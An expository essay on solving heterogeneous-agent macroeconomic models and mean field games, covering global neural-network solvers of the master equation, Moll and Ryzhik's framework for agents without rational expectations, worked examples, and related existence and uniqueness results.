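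This method is fast, but it removes the effect of risk on behaviour. In the earlier example with three individual states, populations A and B had the same expected price tomorrow, but only A's price was uncertain. Near 1, the straight-line approximation to the reward $\sqrt p$ is $1+(p-1)/2$, which gives an expected reward of 1 in both populations, although the true value in population A is 0.966.

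A second-order approximation adds the curvature term $-(p-1)^2/8$ and gives 0.969, so it recovers most of the effect of risk. Several research groups have developed second-order methods for models with a distribution of agents. These require second derivatives with respect to the distribution, which describe how the effect of extra agents in one state depends on the number of agents in another. With 200 individual states, there are 40,000 pairs of states.

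Higher-order approximations are still local, so they describe the economy near its steady state. Moll cites an asset-pricing model studied by Leland Farmer and Alexis Akira Toda in which even a fifth-order approximation is highly inaccurate. That model has a representative agent, so the inaccuracy does not come from the size of the distribution.

### An economy with two stable states

Moll uses a process with a single variable to show what local methods can miss altogether:

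$$dX_t=-V'(X_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,\qquad V(x)=\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac12x^2.$$

One can picture $X$ as a ball rolling on a surface of height $V$, with valleys at $-1$ and $1$ and a hill at 0 between them. In economics, $X=1$ can represent normal times and $X=-1$ a crisis. Without shocks ($\sigma=0$), the ball rolls into one of the valleys and stays there. With shocks, it fluctuates near the bottom of one valley for a long time until a series of shocks in the same direction pushes it over the hill. In the long run, the probability density of $X$ is proportional to $\exp(-2V(x)/\sigma^2)$, which has a peak at each valley.

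When $\sigma=0.4$, the density is about 23 times as high at the bottom of each valley as at the top of the hill. The process spends half its time on each side, and moving from the bottom of one valley to the bottom of the other takes about 120 units of time on average.

Linearising around normal times gives a very different picture. The approximate process is

$$dY_t=-2Y_t\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,\qquad Y=X-1.$$

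The linear model has a standard deviation of 0.2, so reaching the top of the hill would take a fall of five standard deviations. It spends about three ten-millionths of its time below zero, whereas the true process spends half its time there. If the linear economy started in a crisis at $X=-1$, it would close 98% of the gap to normal times within two units of time. The true economy would typically stay in the crisis for far longer.

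Adding higher-order terms improves the description of the jitter around $X=1$ but doesn't produce the jumps. When $\sigma$ is small, their frequency is roughly proportional to $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$. Every derivative of this function is zero at $\sigma=0$, so expanding in powers of $\sigma$ around that point gives a jump frequency of zero at every order.

This example has no agents and no forecasts. But if total output behaved like $X$, households in normal times would need to know the chance of a crisis to decide how much to save, and a local solution would put that chance at zero. Moll therefore wants global methods, which are accurate across all the conditions an economy might reach. There is much less reason to accept their added difficulty in a model whose economy always returns quickly to one steady state.

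### Training a neural network on the master equation

Global methods keep the whole distribution as an input to the value function and approximate that function with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable parameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* explains that the master equation suits this approach because the network has only one equation to satisfy.

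Let $U_\theta$ be the network with parameters $\theta$. For any own state, shock and population, the computer inserts $U_\theta$ into the master equation and calculates the residual $\mathcal{R}_\theta$, the difference between the two sides. It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\mathcal{R}_\theta(x_s,z_s,m_s)^2$$

over a sample of $S$ points, draws new points, and repeats. Nobody has to know the solution beforehand, because the equation itself shows how wrong the network is. A list of 200 shares means only 200 inputs to the network.

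Han, Yang and E developed an early global method of this type in *DeepHAM* (2021), with one network for the value function and another for the policy. Gu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Global Solutions to Master Equations for Continuous Time Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models*, compared three ways of turning the distribution into a finite list of numbers: following a finite number of agents, letting the individual state take finitely many values, and describing the distribution as a combination of a few fixed shapes. They solved the Krusell-Smith economy and other standard models, including one in which firms differ and one from spatial economics.

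These methods usually draw their sample points by simulating the economy under the network's current policy. Schaab and Scheidegger (2026), in *Equilibrium World Models*, point out that this tests the solution only in states its own policy reaches. In the double-well economy, a simulation that began in normal times and never jumped into a crisis would not test the crisis policy, so the reported errors could be tiny even if that policy were badly wrong.

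Schaab and Scheidegger therefore add rare, stressed and hypothetical states to the sample and require the same equilibrium conditions to hold there. To save computing time, they train a second network to approximate expected future values, but they measure the final errors with the exact equations. In a small growth model with rare disasters, the wider sample cut the errors in disaster states by about a factor of ten. In a model of several countries with disasters and irreversible investment, the new method reached a verified solution from nearly all of its random starting points, while the older type of solver never reached one.

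Their third model has a full distribution of wealth. The policy takes as input a summary of the distribution, at least 25 times smaller than the original, which a network learns during training. The simulation still moves the complete distribution, and the errors are still measured in the rational expectations conditions for that distribution. So the method approximates the original equilibrium rather than replacing it with one in which households hold simpler beliefs.

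Schaab and Scheidegger's check covers only the region they chose to sample. Reinforcement learning, which estimates good policies from simulated experience, can also serve as a global solver. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that its algorithms can settle on poor policies without any sign of failure. Outside small problems whose values fit in a table, these algorithms have no general guarantee of finding the best policy.

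### Replacing the population with a history of shocks

Another global method trains the network on a history of common shocks instead of the population distribution. Today's distribution depends on its starting point and all the common shocks since, so if the effect of the starting point fades, a long enough history determines the distribution almost exactly. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička (2025) use this method in *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space*.

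They show how the fading works in a growth model with a representative household, logarithmic utility and capital that lasts one period. Capital $K$ and productivity $A$ then satisfy

$$\log K_t=f(A_{t-1},\dots,A_{t-T})+\alpha^T\log K_{t-T},$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, about one third. Doubling the capital stock ten periods ago would raise today's by only about 0.001%, so ten past values of productivity are nearly as good as knowing capital itself. If the network instead receives the random changes in productivity, the list must also be long enough for old changes in productivity to die out.

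The number of possible histories is enormous, as it was for populations, but the network learns from a sample of them. Training is also easier because the households' behavior does not affect the probabilities of the shocks. When the input is instead the wealth distribution, each change in the policy changes the distributions that the simulation produces, and so the training data.

Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička report these errors:

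| Economy | Input to the network | Mean error | 99.9% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative household | 100 past productivity shocks | under 0.005% | 0.025% |
| 72 age groups holding two assets, with occasional disasters | Histories of three kinds of shock | about 0.03% | 0.32% |
| Differing households and differing firms | 300 years of two kinds of shock (600 numbers) | under 0.2% | about 0.8% |

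For households, an error of 0.1% means that consumption is 0.1% away from the level that expected conditions in the next period would justify. In the representative-household model, the network's policy differed by less than 0.005% on average from a very accurate solution computed with a conventional method. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička warn that in other models, small errors in the equations need not mean equally small errors in the policy. Training took about four minutes on one graphics processor for the representative-household model, which is the simplest. They say their method takes substantially longer than linear ones.

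The history-based method does show that rational agents need not track the distribution if they can track the shocks instead. The computer still tracks both, because it needs the actual population to calculate wages, dividends and the return on capital while it trains the network. A household in the third economy would need 300 years of data on productivity and uncertainty. It would also need the function that turns these 600 numbers into a forecast, which depends on how every type of household and firm has responded to each shock.

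The history must also be much longer in an economy with two stable states. Two copies of the double-well economy that start in different valleys and receive the same shocks stay apart until a run of shocks carries one of them over the hill. With $\sigma=0.4$, this takes about 60 units of time on average. An agent who knew only the shocks from the last ten units of time usually could not tell whether the economy was in a crisis.

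"Intractable" is too strong for the rational expectations problem in 2026. Economists can solve some models with full distributions and large shocks to high accuracy, though this takes much more computation than linear methods. It is still harder to show that a solution is accurate in rare conditions, which are the main reason for wanting a global solution.

### From computers to households

Moll argues that if the best economists with the best computers can barely solve the master equation, it is a stretch to assume that ordinary people do. He also complains that this assumption has made heterogeneous-agent models too computationally demanding for studying financial crises. Each new solver weakens both arguments to the extent that they depend on what can currently be computed.

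The standard defense of rational expectations, which Muth anticipated, is that the assumption describes what people do, not how they work it out. In Milton Friedman's example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles. Households might likewise save as if they had solved the master equation, because experience has taught them good habits or because markets have done the forecasting for them.

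Moll accepts that experience can have this effect in simple models such as Muth's, where farmers can reach the rational forecast by averaging past prices. But the proofs of such results need strong assumptions and describe what happens after unlimited time. In a complicated or changing economy, learning may be slow or never converge. Moll quotes the economist Charles Manski, who observes that a person trying to learn the true probabilities faces the same problem as an economist with limited data. Since economists often can't learn them, Manski finds it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that other people generally do.

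Billiard players can practise a shot thousands of times and see the result at once, but someone saving for retirement gets one attempt. In the double-well economy, a household that has lived through 50 units of normal times has about a two-in-three chance of never having seen a crisis, so it has learned hardly anything from experience about how likely one is. The "as if" defence is therefore least convincing in the economies for which economists most need global solutions.

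Markets can remove the need for some forecasts. A family that takes out a mortgage with a rate fixed for 20 years doesn't have to predict interest rates, because the lender has already priced that risk. No similar contract exists for most people's future wages. Under rational expectations, agents know the market outcome in every possible contingency. Klaus Adam and Albert Marcet, whom Moll cites, object that the markets that could reveal such detailed information often don't exist.

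The defence is stronger in economies where a few numbers forecast prices almost as well as the whole distribution. Households using a simple rule could then behave much like fully rational ones and lose little from their mistakes. Schaab and Scheidegger's success in compressing the distribution suggests this is sometimes possible, but their short summary comes from a network trained on the full model, and households would have to find such a summary some other way.

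### What a fast solver would leave unsolved

If anyone could solve the master equation on a phone in one second, the practical complaint would disappear, and so would the argument that the calculation is too hard for people.

The user would still have to give the phone accurate information about the current distribution of wealth and income, the preferences and debt limits of every type of household, the technology of firms and the probabilities of the common shocks. Economists have to estimate all of these, and they disagree about the results. Manski's objection is about this kind of knowledge, so faster computers don't resolve it.

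The user would also face the coordination problems described earlier, because the solution is the right forecast only if everyone else follows it, and there may be more than one solution. A single forecasting service that everyone consulted could solve these problems, but it would still need the true model.

Computers solve linear models quickly, but these models still make the unrealistic assumption that households know how every future wage and interest rate will respond to each shock. Moll considers rational expectations arguably unrealistic even in models with one representative household, where the calculation is much easier. If the master equation were easy to solve, one could still object to rational expectations because of how much agents would have to know about the economy and about each other.

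## What changes when agents forecast the population wrongly?

A model without rational expectations has to specify what agents believe and what they do when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Both are easiest to understand without common shocks, because the population then follows a single path. Moll and Ryzhik begin with one agent on its own, so that nobody else reacts to its mistakes.

### One agent with wrong beliefs

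An agent can be wrong about how its own state moves. Suppose the state really follows $dX=\alpha\,ds+\sqrt{2\nu}\,dB$, but the agent believes that its drift is $\widehat\mu(x,\alpha)$ and its noise level is $\widehat\nu$. It then solves the HJB equation with the generator of the process it believes in,

$$\rho\widehat u-\partial_t\widehat u=\max_\alpha\{R(x,\alpha)+\widehat{\mathcal A}_\alpha\widehat u\},\qquad \widehat{\mathcal A}_\alpha=\widehat\mu(x,\alpha)\cdot\nabla+\widehat\nu\Delta,$$

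and follows the resulting policy $\pi$. The probability distribution of its actual position still evolves according to the true generator $\mathcal A_\pi$.

A boat starts at distance 1 from a buoy on a still lake, and its pilot has one unit of time. The pilot incurs a penalty of $v^2/2$ per unit of time for running the engine at speed $v$, and a final penalty of $d^2/2$ for finishing at distance $d$ from the buoy. With time $\tau$ left and distance $x$ to go, the best speed is $x/(1+\tau)$, so a pilot with correct beliefs travels at speed ½ and finishes at distance 0.5.

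Suppose the pilot believes a current of speed ½ is carrying the boat towards the buoy. Under this belief, the best speed is $(x-\tau/2)/(1+\tau)$. The pilot starts at speed ¼ and expects to finish at distance 0.25, but the boat finishes at about 0.60.

At the start, the pilot computes a rule that sets the speed based only on the distance and the time left. The pilot follows this rule until the end, even though the predicted positions are wrong. The model leaves out learning, so the pilot never notices that there is no current.

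(In Moll and Ryzhik's formula for the policy, the agent weighs actions by their true effect, $\alpha\cdot\nabla\widehat u$. This gives the same policy as the HJB equation if, as here, the agent is wrong about the current but right about the engine.)

An agent can also be wrong about its environment, such as the price of fuel. Let $\beta_s$ be the environment at date $s$. At time $t$ the agent has seen its path so far, and uses some rule to forecast the rest:

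$$\widehat\beta_{s;t}=\Theta(s,t;\beta_{\le t}),\qquad s>t.$$

The forecast and the value function $\widehat u(x,s;t)$ both depend on two dates, the date $t$ at which the agent makes the forecast and the future date $s$ to which it refers. At each $t$ the agent solves an HJB equation over the remaining dates, acts on the solution for an instant, observes the new environment, and solves again. Unlike the pilot, this agent keeps replacing its policy. If its forecasts are correct, they all describe the same path, so $\widehat u(x,s;t)$ no longer depends on $t$ and the problem reduces to the ordinary HJB equation.

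Agents in a mean field game act on their forecasts of the population they belong to, so their errors change the path they are all trying to predict.

### The system with a perceived generator

Moll and Ryzhik's agents, as the opening section described, project the current distribution $m_t$ forward with the generator $\mathcal B$ that they attribute to the others. Setting $\mathcal B=0$ means that agents expect nobody to move. With $\mathcal B=b\cdot\nabla$, they expect everybody to drift at velocity $b$. With $\widehat m$ and $\widehat u$ as functions of $(x,s;t)$, the full system is

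$$\begin{aligned}
\partial_s\widehat m&=\mathcal B^*\widehat m, &\widehat m(x,t;t)&=m(x,t),\\
\partial_s\widehat u&=\rho\widehat u-\max_\alpha\{\mathcal A_\alpha\widehat u+R(x,\alpha,\widehat m)\}, &\widehat u(x,T;t)&=V(x,\widehat m(\cdot,T;t)),\\
\pi(x,t)&=\arg\max_\alpha\{R(x,\alpha,m_t)+\alpha\cdot\nabla\widehat u(x,t;t)\}, &&\\
\partial_tm(x,t)&=\mathcal A_\pi^*m(x,t), &m(x,0)&=m_0(x).
\end{aligned}$$

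In the first two lines, agents form expectations at each time $t$ by projecting the population forward from its present state, then solving an HJB equation backward with that projection taken as given. In the last two lines, agents take the action that is best at time $t$, and the actual population moves accordingly.

The standard system is the special case $\mathcal B=\mathcal A_\pi$, in which every forecast is correct, so $\widehat m(x,s;t)=m(x,s)$. The HJB equations that agents solve at different times $t$ then contain the same population path and the same final reward, so their solutions agree at every date they share. One function $u(x,s)$ replaces all the $\widehat u(x,s;t)$, agents follow the policy they planned for each date $s$, and only the two standard equations remain.

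### A worked example

In one example, each agent chooses its velocity between time 0 and time 1 to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is half its squared velocity, integrated over time. The second is half the squared distance between its final position and half the final population mean. The initial mean is 1, and there is no discounting.

Take an agent at position $x$ at time $t$, with $\tau=1-t$ left, who expects the final mean to be $M$. Its target is $c=M/2$. Ignoring random shocks for a moment, a constant velocity $v$ costs

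$$\tfrac12v^2\tau+\tfrac12(x+v\tau-c)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$v=-\frac{x-c}{1+\tau}=-\frac{x-c}{2-t},\qquad\text{with planned final position}\qquad \frac{x+\tau c}{1+\tau}.$$

Random shocks don't change the rule. For a fixed target, the HJB equation has the solution

$$\widehat u(x,s)=-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2(2-s)}-\nu\ln(2-s),$$

and the noise $\nu$ appears only in a term that doesn't depend on $x$. Since the rule is linear in $x$, the population mean moves like an agent located at the mean.

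Under rational expectations, the final mean $M$ that agents expect must equal the one that results. At time 0 the average planned final position is $(1+M/2)/2$, so $M=(1+M/2)/2$, which gives $M=2/3$. The mean moves left at a constant speed of 1/3.

Now suppose that agents always believe the mean will stay where it is. At time 0 they expect a final mean of 1, so their target is ½. On average they plan to finish at $(1+\tfrac12)/2=0.75$, and set off at speed ¼. As the mean falls, so does the target, and they keep revising their plans. Writing $E(t)$ for the actual mean, the target is $E/2$ at each moment, and

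$$E'=-\frac{E-E/2}{2-t}=-\frac{E}{2(2-t)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad E(t)=\sqrt{\frac{2-t}{2}}.$$

The final mean is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$.

| Time | Actual mean, which agents expect to last | Average planned final position | Mean under rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.667 |

At time 0, every agent expects the others to stay put, but the average agent plans to move a quarter of a unit. An agent who noticed that the others were in its own situation would forecast 0.75 instead of 1. The average agent would then plan to finish at 0.6875, and repeating the reasoning gives 0.672, then 0.668, approaching the rational answer of 2/3. Agents with a fixed $\mathcal B$ do not take any of these steps.

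Agents with a wrong generator can still behave correctly. Suppose agents believe that all the others drift left at speed 1/3, wherever they are. At time 0 they forecast a final mean of 2/3, the actual mean then falls at speed 1/3, and the forecast stays correct. $\mathcal B$ differs from $\mathcal A_\pi$ because an agent's true velocity, $-(x-1/3)/(2-t)$, depends on its position. The agents mispredict how spread out the population will be, but this doesn't change their behaviour because their rewards depend only on the mean.

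Agents can also hold different beliefs, and the model then has to track the distribution of agents holding each belief. If half the agents in the example expect no change and the other half correctly foresee the outcome, the final mean is about 0.688. The half with correct foresight has to account for the other half's mistakes.

### What the agents lose

Without rational expectations, no single value function describes an agent's prospects over time. Let $\widetilde u(x,t)=\widehat u(x,t;t)$ be the value an agent assigns to its position at time $t$, using its forecast at that time. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

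$$\rho\widetilde u-\partial_t\widetilde u=\max_\alpha\{R(x,\alpha,m_t)+\mathcal A_\alpha\widetilde u\}-\partial_t\widehat u(x,s;t)\big|_{s=t}.$$

The last term is the effect of revising the forecast, and it disappears only if the revisions don't change the agent's expected reward.

In the worked example, the remaining cost of an agent at the mean with no random shocks should fall as the agent incurs the cost of moving. Under rational expectations, it falls from 0.111 to 0.056. If agents expect the population not to change, it is 0.0625 at both time 0 and time 1, even though the agent incurs a movement cost of 0.043 in between. The agent moves closer to its target, but the target moves away just enough to keep the remaining cost constant.

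The two equations also stop being adjoint, because agents replace their plans before carrying them out. The policy planned in the HJB equation solved at time $t$ matches the policy that moves the population at $s=t$, but generally not for $s>t$.

The outcome is also no longer a Nash equilibrium over time, because an agent with a better forecast could do better. In the example, an agent who knew that the others would finish at 0.707 on average would aim for half of that from the start. If it began at position 1 and there were no random shocks, its cost would be 0.1045 instead of 0.1058, about 1.3% lower.

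Under rational expectations the same agent's cost is 0.1111, higher than when everybody forecasts wrongly. In this example the rational expectations system gives agents a lower value than Moll and Ryzhik's system, although they remark that it may give a higher one. Agents who foresee the fall in the mean move further left, which moves everyone's target further away. Agents who expect no change move less and end up better off as a group, although each of them would gain from a correct forecast.

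### Temporary equilibrium

Agents still choose the best action given their beliefs, and they observe the present population correctly. The population still moves according to the true generator. Moll and Ryzhik identify this combination with what economists call a temporary equilibrium, in which the economy is in Nash equilibrium at a given time, with agents optimising given expectations that may be wrong.

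John Hicks and Erik Lindahl developed the idea independently in books published in 1939, and Jean-Michel Grandmont extended it in the 1970s and 1980s. In Hicks's version, time is divided into "weeks". Markets clear each Monday given what people expect at the time, whether or not anyone foresaw the new prices.

The requirement of equilibrium at each moment is easy to overlook in the worked example, where an agent's reward doesn't depend on how fast the others are moving now. It matters in the selling game from the opening section, where the price falls at $\theta$ times the average selling speed. Let $V$ be that average speed, and suppose each investor believes that today's $V$ will last indefinitely. Holding an inventory $q$ then costs $\phi q^2+\theta Vq$ per unit of time, and far from the deadline the best selling speed is

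$$v=\sqrt{\frac{\phi}{\kappa}}\left(q+\frac{\theta V}{2\phi}\right).$$

Investors sell faster if they think the others are selling faster, but the average of their speeds must itself equal $V$. With $\kappa=\phi=1$ and average inventory $E$, this requires $V=E+\theta V/2$, or

$$V=\frac{E}{1-\theta/2}.$$

For $\theta=1$, investors sell their average inventory at a rate of 2, compared with 1.28 under rational expectations and 1 if selling doesn't move the price. They sell too fast because they treat the present selling pressure as permanent. As $\theta$ approaches 2, their selling rate grows without limit, and at $\theta=2$ no rate is consistent with everybody's choices. Under rational expectations, an equilibrium rate exists for every $\theta$, so this temporary equilibrium can fail to exist where the rational one exists, even though it requires agents to know less.

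Moll and Ryzhik's agents must still know the entire present distribution and, in general, forecast how all of it will evolve. The system drops only the requirement that this forecast be correct. Agents' problems become small when they forecast prices directly, as the next section explains.

### One pass through time

A fixed $\mathcal B$ removes the loop of guesses and corrections that the standard system requires. Given today's distribution, the first equation gives the forecast, the second gives the value function and the third gives the policy. The computer then moves the actual population forward one step and repeats the calculation from the new distribution.

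If $\mathcal B$ must equal $\mathcal A_\pi$, the calculation becomes circular again, because the forecast depends on the policy that the calculation is supposed to find. This makes the rational expectations system harder to solve, although it is shorter to write down.

Moll and Ryzhik suggest that dropping rational expectations may therefore save computing time. The saving isn't guaranteed, because each time $t$ needs its own HJB equation. With 100 time steps, the first equation covers 100 steps, the next 99, and so on, which makes 5,050 backward steps. One round of the standard loop takes 100, so the single pass without rational expectations takes about as many backward steps as 50 rounds of the loop. In the worked example, the loop comes within 0.002 of the answer after four rounds.

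The single pass has a clearer advantage when the loop doesn't converge. Suppose each agent's target were $-3$ times the final mean. The rational equilibrium has a final mean of 0.2, but starting from a guess of 1, the loop gives $-1$, then 2, then $-2.5$, moving further away each time. The single pass can't diverge in this way because it has no guesses to update. In this example, the loop can also be made to converge by moving the guess only part of the way to the new value each time.

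### Earlier games with agents who do not anticipate

Several earlier models are exceptions to Moll and Ryzhik's claim that all the mathematical mean field games they know of assume rational expectations.

*On quasi-stationary Mean Field Games models* (Mouzouni, 2017) studies agents who wrongly assume that the population will never change. At each moment, they choose the best plan for the indefinite future under that assumption, and they plan again when the population changes. Mouzouni suggests that people might behave this way in a panic.

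In Moll and Ryzhik's notation, the model has $\mathcal B=0$ and an infinite horizon. Because agents expect the same conditions at every future date, the value function depends on time only through the current population, and the HJB equation has no time derivative:

$$\rho\widehat u=\max_\alpha\{R(x,\alpha,m_t)+\alpha\cdot\nabla\widehat u+\sigma'\Delta\widehat u\},\qquad \partial_tm=-\mathrm{div}(\pi m)+\sigma\Delta m.$$

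Mathematicians call such a system quasi-stationary because it combines a stationary equation for the agents' plans with a moving population. The noise level of the shocks agents expect, $\sigma'$, may differ from that of the shocks they receive, $\sigma$, so the model allows for errors about the agent's own state as well as about the population. Mouzouni defines an equilibrium over time as "the history of local Nash equilibria", which is close to the economists' temporary equilibrium.

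Mouzouni also shows that agents who always expect the population to stay as it is can reach the same equilibrium as rational agents. If agents dislike crowding and the cost of speed is quadratic, the population converges exponentially fast to the stationary equilibrium of the ordinary mean field game, provided that it starts close enough and $\sigma'=\sigma$. Once the population is stationary, the agents' forecast is correct. Whether the population also converges from more distant starting points was an open problem.

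In *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games* (2020), agents with finitely many states and actions also treat the current distribution as constant, so each agent faces a standard problem with fixed transition probabilities. In *On quasi-stationary Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022), Camilli and Marchi extended Mouzouni's approach to games in which agents respond to each other's actions as well as positions, as in the selling game. They called the usual assumption, that an individual can forecast the population at any later time, "somewhat restrictive" for applications such as pedestrian motion.

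An older line of work shortens the agents' horizon instead of changing their forecasts. Degond, Herty and Liu (2014), in *Meanfield games and model predictive control*, let agents optimise over a short interval that moves forward with time, a method called model predictive control. As the interval shrinks to zero, each agent moves in the direction that lowers its cost fastest, given where the others are now, which is called a best-reply strategy. Degond and colleagues considered optimisation over a long horizon "a bit unrealistic" and saw a short but finite horizon as a compromise.

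In the worked example, best-reply agents act as if the game were about to end. Setting $\tau=0$ in the formula for the velocity gives $E'=-E/2$, so the final mean is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$. They move too far, whereas agents who expect no change don't move far enough:

| Agents' behaviour | Average speed at the start | Final mean | Cost for an agent at the mean, without random shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
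| Rational expectations | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| Expect the mean to stay where it is | 0.250 | 0.707 | 0.106 |
| Best reply | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.125 |

Best-reply models are weaker evidence against Moll and Ryzhik's claim. Their agents look only an instant ahead and don't need a forecast, so they can be described as shortsighted instead of mistaken. When the horizon shrinks to zero, the HJB equation disappears too. *Comparing the best reply strategy and mean field games* (2019) is left with a single equation for the population, in which agents respond only to the current density. Still, a companion paper, *From mean field games to the best reply strategy* (2019), points out that the optimisation in a mean field game implicitly assumes agents consider the population's evolution over long periods.

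*Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) models agents who plan over a limited horizon and have only noisy estimates of their true objective. This also departs from the standard game, but it weakens agents' ability to optimise, which Moll and Ryzhik leave intact.

Moll and Ryzhik's claim is true of the standard theory but not of the mathematical literature as a whole. Mouzouni dropped rational expectations more than seven years before their paper, which doesn't cite that work. Their framework is more general, though. Agents can expect the population to move in any way that a generator can describe, over a finite or infinite horizon, and the framework extends to common shocks and to beliefs about prices. They also connect these models to economists' debates about expectations, which the quasi-stationary papers don't discuss.

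### Does the system have a solution, and only one?

Moll and Ryzhik state that their focus is on modelling, and they prove neither existence nor uniqueness. Mouzouni proved both for the special case $\mathcal B=0$ with an infinite horizon, under conditions that include periodic states and rewards that vary smoothly with the distribution.

The proof relies on the policy depending only on the present population. For any distribution, the stationary HJB equation has one solution, up to a constant when agents minimize their long-run average cost. Mouzouni shows that similar distributions lead to similar value functions with similar slopes, and so to similar policies. The Fokker-Planck equation therefore becomes an equation for $m$ alone, which can be solved forward from $m_0$. A fixed-point argument shows that a solution exists. It is unique because the gap between any two solutions would start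 at zero and grow at a rate at most proportional to its size, so it would remain zero.

This last step, known as Gronwall's lemma, replaces the usual uniqueness proof, which relies on the adjoint link. Camilli, Marchi and Mendico (2024) point out in *A note on first order quasi-stationary Mean Field Games* that the link is missing here, but that uniqueness no longer requires agents to dislike crowding.

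A variation on the worked example shows why. Suppose agents start at an average position of 0.1 and want to finish near 2 if the final mean is positive, but near $-2$ if it is negative. They finish at $(0.1+2)/2=1.05$ on average if everybody expects a positive final mean, and at $-0.95$ if everybody expects a negative one. Both expectations come true, so there are at least two rational equilibria. If agents instead expect the mean to stay at its present value, the only possible outcome is that they see a positive mean, head for 2 and finish at 1.05 on average. Their forecasts depend only on what they see, so they can't all switch to expecting a negative mean just because they expect each other to.

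Mouzouni's argument would probably extend to other fixed generators. The forecast at every later date depends only on $m_t$ and $\mathcal B$, so the policy is again a function of the present population, and now also of the date. The extension would require a proof that the slope of $\widehat u(x,t;t)$ varies smoothly enough with $m_t$, and none of the papers discussed here proves this for a general $\mathcal B$.

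Camilli, Marchi and Mendico show what could go wrong when agents receive no random shocks, so that nothing smooths out their value functions. For a fixed population, the stationary equation can have several solutions that differ by more than a constant, and the best direction of movement can jump when the population changes slightly. They prove existence under a restrictive condition, which holds, for example, if one location is always free of cost and every other location always has a positive cost, whatever the population does. Even then, they can't guarantee uniqueness.

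Camilli and Marchi face a different difficulty, because in their games an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. They prove existence and uniqueness when that dependence is weak enough. In the selling game, the counterpart of one of their conditions is that an increase of 1 in the average selling speed must raise each investor's best speed by less than 1. With $\kappa=\phi=1$, the best speed rises by $\theta/2$, so the condition fails at $\theta=2$, the value at which no consistent speed exists. Their theorem doesn't cover the selling game, since it assumes bounded speeds and periodic states. For some agents who remember the population's past, they also prove existence without requiring weak dependence, but they don't prove uniqueness.

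Work on learning doesn't yet cover agents who optimise against a wrong forecast. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, prove existence and uniqueness for a large population of agents who become more likely to enter a market after it has paid them well. These agents neither forecast nor plan, so the model has no HJB equation and the theorem doesn't apply to agents who do.

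## Which simpler forecasts make the agents' problem small?

The agents in the last section forecast the population wrongly, but the population followed a single path. Common shocks create many possible paths, and an agent with rational expectations needs a value function that covers every population that can occur along them. The size of this problem depends on how many variables the agent needs, under its own beliefs, to forecast what it cares about, so wrong beliefs don't automatically make the problem smaller.

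### Wrong beliefs about the population

Moll and Ryzhik first let agents hold wrong beliefs about both the population and the common shock. An agent at time $t$ believes that

$$\partial_s\widehat m_s=\mathcal B^*_{\widehat Z_s}\widehat m_s,\qquad d\widehat Z_s=\sqrt{2\widehat\beta}\,dW_s,\qquad s\ge t,$$

starting from the actual population and the actual shock. Here $\mathcal B_z$ is the generator that the agent attributes to the others when the shock is $z$, and $\widehat\beta$ is the size it attributes to the common shocks. Its value function then satisfies

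$$\rho\widehat U-\partial_t\widehat U=\max_\alpha\{R(x,z,\alpha,m)+\mathcal A_\alpha\widehat U\}+\widehat\beta\Delta_z\widehat U+\int\frac{\delta\widehat U}{\delta m}\,[\mathcal B_z^*m](y)\,dy.$$

This is the master equation with $\widehat\beta$ in place of $\beta$ and $\mathcal B_z$ in place of $\mathcal A_{\pi,z}$. It is somewhat easier to solve, because the agent takes the others' behaviour as given instead of deriving it from its own value function. But $\widehat U$ still depends on the whole distribution.

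Suppose a household believes that everyone else saves one percentage point more of their income than they do. It will expect too much capital and too low an interest rate, but to make this forecast it still has to follow rich and poor households separately through every possible sequence of booms and slumps.

Some wrong beliefs make the problem smaller. If agents think the others' movements don't depend on the common shock, so that $\mathcal B_z$ is the same for every $z$, they expect the population to follow one path. Their value function then depends only on their own state, the shock and the date.

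Or suppose households in the Krusell-Smith economy believe that everyone's wealth grows by 2% in a boom year and shrinks by 2% in a slump. They then expect total wealth $K$ to change by the same percentage, however it is distributed. Prices depend only on $K$, productivity and a fixed amount of labour, so a household needs to know only $K$ and the current state of productivity to forecast prices any number of years ahead.

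### Forecasting prices directly

When rewards depend on the population only through a few prices, agents can skip the population altogether. Moll proposes that they forecast the prices themselves. In Moll and Ryzhik's simplest version, an agent at time $t$ believes that

$$d\widehat p_s=\widehat\mu_p(\widehat p_s)\,ds+\widehat\sigma_p(\widehat p_s)\,dW_s,\qquad \widehat p_t=p_t.$$

For example, a household might believe that the interest rate moves toward 10%, closing the gap at a rate of one tenth per year, with some random variation. If the interest rate is 8% today, the household expects it to be about 9.3% in ten years.

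This perceived process has the Markov property by assumption. Actual prices lack it, as the example with populations A and B showed, but an agent's plan depends on what it believes. The value function can therefore take prices as an argument instead of the distribution:

$$\rho\widehat U-\partial_t\widehat U=\max_\alpha\{\widetilde R(x,z,\alpha,p)+\mathcal A_\alpha\widehat U\}+\beta\Delta_z\widehat U+\widehat{\mathcal A}_p\widehat U,\qquad \widehat U=\widehat U(x,z,p,t).$$

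The operator $\widehat{\mathcal A}_p$ is the generator of the perceived price process. With a single price,

$$\widehat{\mathcal A}_p\widehat U=\widehat\mu_p\,\partial_p\widehat U+\tfrac12\widehat\sigma_p^2\,\partial_{pp}\widehat U.$$

This term replaces the integral over the population, so the result is an ordinary HJB equation with a few extra variables.

In the equation, shocks to prices are unrelated to shocks to $Z$. In the Krusell-Smith economy, however, a rise in productivity raises the wage and the interest rate at once. Agents who know this hold joint beliefs about prices and productivity. Their equation has the same number of variables but an additional term, which depends on how the value changes when $z$ and $p$ move together.

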